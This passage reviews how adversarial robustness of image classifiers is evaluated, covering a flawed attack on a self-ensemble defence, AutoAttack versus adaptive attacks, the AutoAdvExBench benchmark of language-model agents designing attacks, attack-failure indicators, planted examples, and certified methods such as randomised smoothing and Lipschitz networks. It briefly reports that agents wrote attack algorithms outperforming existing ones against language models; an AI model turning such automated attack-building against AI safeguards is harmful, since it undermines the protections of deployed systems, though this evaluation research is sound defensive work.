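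In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) measured a total change of 15.8/255 after the second round, 23.6/255 after the third and about 30.5/255 after the fourth. Twenty rounds could therefore change a picture by up to 160/255, or 20 times the budget, and one of the published attack's pictures was changed by about 83/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, before Fort published his note in January 2025.

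#### The amended attack

A corrected version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), later replaced the first report. It includes results from a second group that had tested the defence independently. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 on 100 test images. In rows four to six, each attack adds something to the one in the row above.

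| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Different loss, more averaging and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best combination of the two groups' attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Removing CrossMax while computing the attack lowered accuracy more than either of the other two additions to plain PGD, on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with an ordinary average, attacked that simpler model, and then tested the altered images on the complete defence. This worked better than attacking the defence directly because CrossMax was masking the gradients.

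The second group's attack used APGD, the main component of AutoAttack, with CrossMax removed and 100 random runs per gradient. It began with a budget of 24/255, reduced it to 16/255 and finished at 8/255. This is legitimate, unlike the first attack's error, because the final pictures stay within the 8/255 budget. APGD has this option, but it is off by default.

In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates on CIFAR-100 of 52% for AutoAttack and more than 85% for their own adaptive attack. These rates count every wrong answer as a success, but the model already misclassified about 36% of the images without an attack. Of the 64.1% it classified correctly, AutoAttack caused errors on about a quarter and the adaptive attack on about four-fifths.

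The near-zero result from November 2024 is not valid. Fort's own attack, which kept to the budget, left a "preliminary" robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He tested a stronger version of the defence that used all 54 layers of its network, so his result and the 13.6% could both be right. Zhang and colleagues had to use the public training code because the larger models were not available. For the version they could test, a robust accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-100 is no longer credible.

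Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks changed what people see. He showed a lecture audience two altered images, a house that the model called a road and a sea that it called a mountain, and gave them a short list of possible answers. The audience agreed with the model. This is the same problem of changed labels at 8/255, but we can't tell from two selected pictures how often it happened. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations resembled the new label.

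### Fixed suites or adaptive attacks?

Scores for different models are comparable only if evaluators tested the models in the same way. A fixed suite makes this easy, since anyone can run AutoAttack without designing an attack, and two people who run it on the same model should get nearly the same result. Errors are also less likely to go unnoticed, because many people have used and checked AutoAttack's code, while an attack written for one defence may have had no other users. For example, four experienced researchers, two of whom had helped to break many earlier defences, missed the error in the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere".

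We have to rely on the attacker's skill mainly when an adaptive attack fails. If it succeeds, anyone can check that the altered pictures stay within the budget and fool the model, but a failed attack allows no such check. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving these pictures and checking them with a separate program, which would have caught the original error.

Defences can also become tuned to a fixed suite. Yu and colleagues describe dummy-class defences as strategically exploiting the limits of current tests. Their results don't establish that the designers intended this, and tuning can happen unintentionally. Suppose a research group tries ten designs, all with a true robust accuracy of 45%, and AutoAttack overstates each design's accuracy by a different amount between 0 and 20 points. If the group publishes the design with the highest score, it will publish the one whose accuracy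 AutoAttack overstates most.

Recent work still relies on the suite to test defences of this difficult kind. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. The paper reports that, without adversarial training, the network reaches 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 under AutoAttack's version for random defences, which averages over 20 runs. Habibi and colleagues chose their comparisons partly because the test is reproducible.

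The 76.63% is higher than the leading network's 73.71% on RobustBench's April 2026 list, although the two tests differ. Habibi and colleagues also ran black-box attacks, transfer attacks and PGD, but for random versions of the network, PGD averaged over only five runs, while the best attacks on "Ensemble everything everywhere" needed about 100. They also compare their network with DiffPure at 71.29%, although Lee and Kim had reduced DiffPure to 46.84% three years earlier. The new network may withstand stronger attacks, but its AutoAttack score alone is weak evidence that it will.

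Many empirical defences of this kind have never been tested independently, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that attacks have eventually broken all of them except adversarial training. But they are right to ask for more evidence when a new defence combines ideas that have failed before, and their own attack needed only known techniques.

Evaluators can get this evidence and still keep results comparable. In all three cases, the stronger attacks reused standard methods such as PGD, APGD or AutoAttack itself, after researchers had supplied better gradients, more averaging or the right goal. Evaluators can report the standard AutoAttack score for comparison and use the lowest score from any valid attack as the estimate of robustness, as RobustBench does with its two columns.

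### Can AI agents supply the adaptive attacks?

The remaining obstacle is the labour of designing an attack for each defence. AutoAdvExBench (Carlini et al., 2025) tests whether an agent, a language model that can run programs and revise its own work, could do this work.

Its 75 defences come from research papers and a Google course on testing robustness. Carlini and colleagues began with 612,495 papers and used a simple text classifier to reduce them to about 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. GPT-4o, a language model, then picked out 1,652 that seemed to propose defences. Manual checks left the 211 papers mentioned earlier, and code from 46 of these still worked. Some papers contained several defences or had more than one implementation, so the 46 papers gave 51 real-world programs. The other 24 defences, from the Google course, are simplified versions of published ones.

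For each defence, the agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet or 0.3 for MNIST. It has to return altered versions of the images. Carlini and colleagues count the defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

They divided the work into four tasks, and counted how many of the 51 real-world defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful model on this group, completed at each stage:

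| Task | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence and obtain its predictions | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute gradients | 22 |
| Attack it with one step (FGSM) | 13 |
| Attack it with many steps (PGD) | 11 |

The final figure, 11 of 51 real-world defences, is the benchmark's 21%. The same model broke 13 of the 24 course exercises (54%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises (75%) but fewer of the real-world defences, so a different model did best on each set.

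Much of the difficulty came from old and untidy research code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. But they also struggled when a defence required an adaptive attack. When the gradients existed but pointed in useless directions, the agent never found the right fix. Showing it a published attack on the defence didn't help much.

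A perfect score may be impossible, because some of the defences may be truly robust. For example, the network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, just over half its 87.14% on unaltered images, so even AutoAttack would not count as breaking it. Carlini and colleagues caution that breaking a defence in the benchmark does not conclusively refute the original, because they may have used poor settings or a simplified version of it.

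The results date from early 2025 and are weak evidence of what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) still cites 21% and 75% as the best results on the benchmark. It also reports that newer agents wrote attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones against language models. It argues that automated attacks of this kind should become the minimum test for a defence.

Cost would be less of an obstacle with language-model agents than with human experts. In AutoAdvExBench, the language models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. If evaluators gave the same agent the same computing budget for every defence, they could adapt attacks to each defended model and keep some of the comparability of a fixed suite. They would still need a separate program to check every altered image, since an agent can make the same perturbation-budget error as a person.

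## What can show that a model is robust and not merely hard to attack?

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is too weak. To find out which, evaluators can test the attack itself or replace it with a mathematical proof of robustness.

### Checks on the attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini and colleagues, lists results that a correctly run attack should produce whether or not the model is robust. If one is missing, the attack is probably faulty.

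An attack without a budget should succeed on every image, because the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class. If the attack still fails, its failure within a budget of 8/255 is no evidence of robustness. Distances between images also limit how robust a model can be. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar digit with another label is less than 9, so a claim that typical digits withstand larger changes must be wrong.

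An attack's success rate should eventually level off as the number of steps increases. If doubling the steps raises it, the first run stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually level off within that range, though some have needed a million steps. Levelling off is weak evidence of robustness by itself, since PGD also stops improving when every gradient is zero.

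White-box attacks should succeed at least as often as black-box ones. If they succeed less often, the model is probably masking its gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because average success rates can hide images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. This check is weaker for randomised defences, because they also hindered the gradient-free attacks of the time.

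A larger perturbation budget should never lower an attack's success rate. If it does, the attack is searching the larger space poorly, as the uncapped L1 attack of Shirian and colleagues did.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest testing the attack on a weakened version of the defence. For example, the evaluator can fix the defence's random choices at one value or remove a protective component. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty. An evaluator who has written a new attack should first try it on a model known to be vulnerable.

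Carlini and colleagues stress that the list is neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could pass every check, and the work of Mądry and colleagues on adversarial training does not satisfy all of them. The checks also mainly detect attacks that are too weak, so they can miss an attack that exceeds its perturbation budget, as the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" did.

### Indicators of attack failure

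Researchers often neglect such guidelines because applying them takes time and judgement. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines six warning signs that a program can detect in a gradient attack.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the faulty component in the backward pass (BPDA) |
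| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random choices (EOT) |
| Silent success | The search finds an adversarial example but ends on an image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss is still improving at the end | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified version of the defence but not the complete one | Attack all components together |
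| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

To detect incomplete optimisation, the program measures how much of the attack's total improvement came in the last ten steps. Suppose the attack's lowest loss falls from 4 to 1 over the whole run, and from 1.1 to 1 in the last ten steps. The late improvement is 0.1 out of 3, or 3.3%, which is above the 1% threshold, so the attack should run for longer.

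Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences, using 100 images for each. Most of the original evaluations were already known to be wrong. Every evaluation triggered at least one indicator, and the suggested fixes reduced robust accuracy from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, from 48% to 0% for an ensemble of networks, and from 75% to 3% for a defence that rejects suspicious images. On an adversarially trained network, PGD left accuracy at 48% and triggered no indicator.

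The fixes reduced a k-winners-take-all network's accuracy under attack from 67% to 9%, but two indicators still suggested that the attack could be improved. This was plausible because Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network of this type to 0.16%.

A warning doesn't always mean that the score is far too high. Pintor and colleagues also tested six published robust classifiers, and attacks without a budget failed on at least two of ten images for each one. They call these evaluations unreliable but did not produce stronger attacks that lowered the scores. A search that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within a budget of 8/255, so this indicator is better treated as a reason to investigate.

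### Planting an adversarial example

If an evaluator knew that an adversarial example existed, he could simply check whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, create this situation by altering the defence. For a network with an ordinary final layer, their test works as follows:

1. Take a test image and make randomly changed copies of it, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its edge.
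2. Run the original image and all the copies through the defended network, stopping before the final layer.
3. Train a new final layer to answer "inside" for the original and the inner copies, and "edge" for the rest. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Scale the new layer so that its outputs cover the same range as the original logits, since unusually large or small logits can make an attack fail.
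5. Run the original attack on the altered network, starting from the original image. The attack succeeds if it finds any image within the budget that the network labels "edge".

Every copy at the edge is a planted adversarial example, so if the attack finds none, the failure is due to the attack. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95.

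The test must also be hard enough, so Zimmermann and colleagues run a random search with about as many tries as the attack makes. If the random search succeeds nearly as often, passing the test is only weak evidence that the attack is effective. The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner copies or by moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted examples. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version, easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, and then comparing the attack's success rate with that of random search.

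When a defence includes a detector, the attack used to evaluate it needs to be tested in two ways. In the first test, the planted examples get past the detector, and the attack has to find an example that gets past it. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this test if the detector rarely rejects anything. In the second, the attack has to find an example that the detector rejects, which is hard to do reliably if it ignores the detector.

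The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For one of the two, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. When Zimmermann and colleagues froze these statistics and increased PGD from 20 steps to 75, the test score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence was a detector whose designers had attacked only the classifier. An attack on both the classifier and the detector reduced its robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

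The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. One attack was designed to change the network's predicted label rather than move it away from the correct label, so when the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not reveal this error because the altered network always classifies the starting image correctly. For the other defence, the test was too easy because random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

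All 13 defences turned out to be much weaker than reported, so the result shows how often the test catches a weak evaluation, not how common weak evaluations are. An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks broke their defences but scored below 0.95, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can provide a certificate (a proof of robustness within a stated budget) for any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. It draws the noise for each pixel value separately from a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma).

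Like diffusion purification, smoothing adds noise, but it also comes with a proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to calculate the guaranteed L2 radius from the vote share alone. Suppose σ is 0.25 and at least 90% of all possible noisy copies of a picture get the label "cat". If an attacker changes the picture by δ, every noisy copy also shifts by δ, and some may cross into another class.

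The proof considers the classifier that would lose the most "cat" votes. It has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For 90% of the cloud to lie on the "cat" side, this boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the picture, because 90% of a bell curve lies below that point. The distance is therefore

0.25 × 1.28 ≈ 0.32

If the attacker moves the picture by 0.2 towards the boundary, at least 68% of the copies still get the label "cat". At 0.32, the share can fall to 50%, and beyond that "cat" could lose. Any other classifier with the same initial vote share would keep at least as many votes, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the network's internals.

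In general, let p be the lower bound on the top label's vote share, and Φ(z) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. After a change δ, the top label's share is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. This share stays above one half as long as

‖δ‖₂ < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for two classes, the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

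Nobody can classify every possible noisy copy, so a program estimates p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to estimate its share. If about 90.3% of the 100,000 get the label "cat", the true share is at least 90%, with 99.9% confidence. The sample size also limits the radius. With σ = 0.25, even if all the copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 0.95 for 100,000 copies and about 0.38 for 100.

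Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the graphics card used in the experiments. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies of the picture and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The program gives no answer if the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can often cause this by making a change just inside the certified radius.

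### Lipschitz networks

Another kind of certificate limits how much a network's outputs can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if a change of length d in the input never changes the list of logits by more than L × d. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting L2 radius as

(highest logit − second-highest logit) / (√2 × L)

The √2 is there because a change in the outputs can lower one logit and raise the other at the same time. If L is 1 and the two highest logits are 0.9 and 0.3, the certified radius is 0.6/1.41, or about 0.42. The calculation needs only one run of the network.

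For an ordinary network, this usually gives a radius too small to be useful. The simplest bound on L multiplies the constants of all the layers, so 20 layers that can each double a change give a bound of about a million. Designers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of at most 1, often using orthogonal matrices, which rotate their input without stretching it. They also have to train for a large gap between the two highest logits, or the certified radius will be correct but close to zero.

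This method doesn't yet suit every kind of network. Attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Formal verification can in principle check an existing network's robustness without changing its design. A complete verifier either proves that no perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification or returns one that does. But for common networks this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Faster verifiers use approximations and may return no answer even for an image on which the network is robust.

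### What a certificate leaves open

If the proof and its implementation are correct, no attack within the certified radius can succeed, so the result doesn't depend on which attacks the evaluator ran. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Reporting both bounds for the same model shows the range in which its robust accuracy lies.

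The guarantee still depends on the norm and the budget. An L2 radius of 0.32 usually doesn't cover a small rotation, because the rotation changes the image by much more than that in L2. On CIFAR-10, the same radius guarantees robustness to L-infinity changes of only 0.32/55.4, or about 1.5/255.

A certificate shows that a model's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Suppose a deployed model receives an image whose true label nobody knows. If the certified radius is larger than the attacker's budget, the model would have given the unaltered image the same label, so the attacker has not changed the answer. But the model may have been wrong about the original image, or the attacker may have altered the image enough that people would now label it differently, as with the MNIST digits of Tramèr and colleagues.

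The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train large Lipschitz networks in a 16-bit number format and update their orthogonal matrices with a shortened formula. To correct the resulting errors, which accumulate, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data. If each of 32 layers still stretched changes to its input by 0.1% more than the proof assumes, the true Lipschitz constant could be 1.001³², or about 1.03, and a reported radius of 0.42 should be 0.41. A strict guarantee has to account for this small difference.

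Smoothing certificates can be wrong by chance. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of giving too large a radius. Hu and colleagues consider this unsuitable for security-critical uses and say that reducing the risk requires many more noisy copies. The drawback seems smaller than they suggest. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.25, cutting the risk to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from about 0.95 to 0.91.

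### Certified results in 2026

Hu and colleagues report the best certified accuracy among Lipschitz networks on most of the standard image tests. The table compares their results with the 2019 smoothing results on ImageNet. All budgets are measured in L2 distance.

| Data and method | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
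| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, smoothing (2019) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet, smoothing (2019) | 1 | 57% | 37% |

On ImageNet, smoothing from 2019 is still well ahead of LipNeXt, the new Lipschitz network. Smoothing certified 49% of images at a budget of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at less than a third of that budget. The smoothing figures come from only 500 images, but the gap at a budget of 1 is too large for sampling error to explain. LipNeXt's advantage is speed, since it needs one run per image and smoothing needed about 100,000.

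Certified robustness often comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. The ImageNet version of LipNeXt trained for the larger budget classifies 41.0% of them correctly, 16 points fewer than the version trained for the smaller one. With smoothing, more noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. On CIFAR-10 the loss of accuracy has become small. LipNeXt, trained with extra synthetic images, classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly, about two points fewer than the normally trained network on RobustBench.

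The CIFAR-10 results can also be compared with the best attack-based score after converting the budget. An L2 radius of 108/255 covers every L-infinity change of up to about 1.9/255, so LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of at least 55.8% at that L-infinity budget. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites work that used this kind of conversion to get leading certified results for L-infinity. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and its measured accuracy at 1.9/255 should be at least as high.

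The measured score is at least 18 points higher than the certified one at the same L-infinity budget. The gap in true robustness could be larger or smaller. LipNeXt may withstand many changes that its certificate doesn't cover, especially since the conversion between norms assumes the worst case. A stronger attack could also lower the other network's score.
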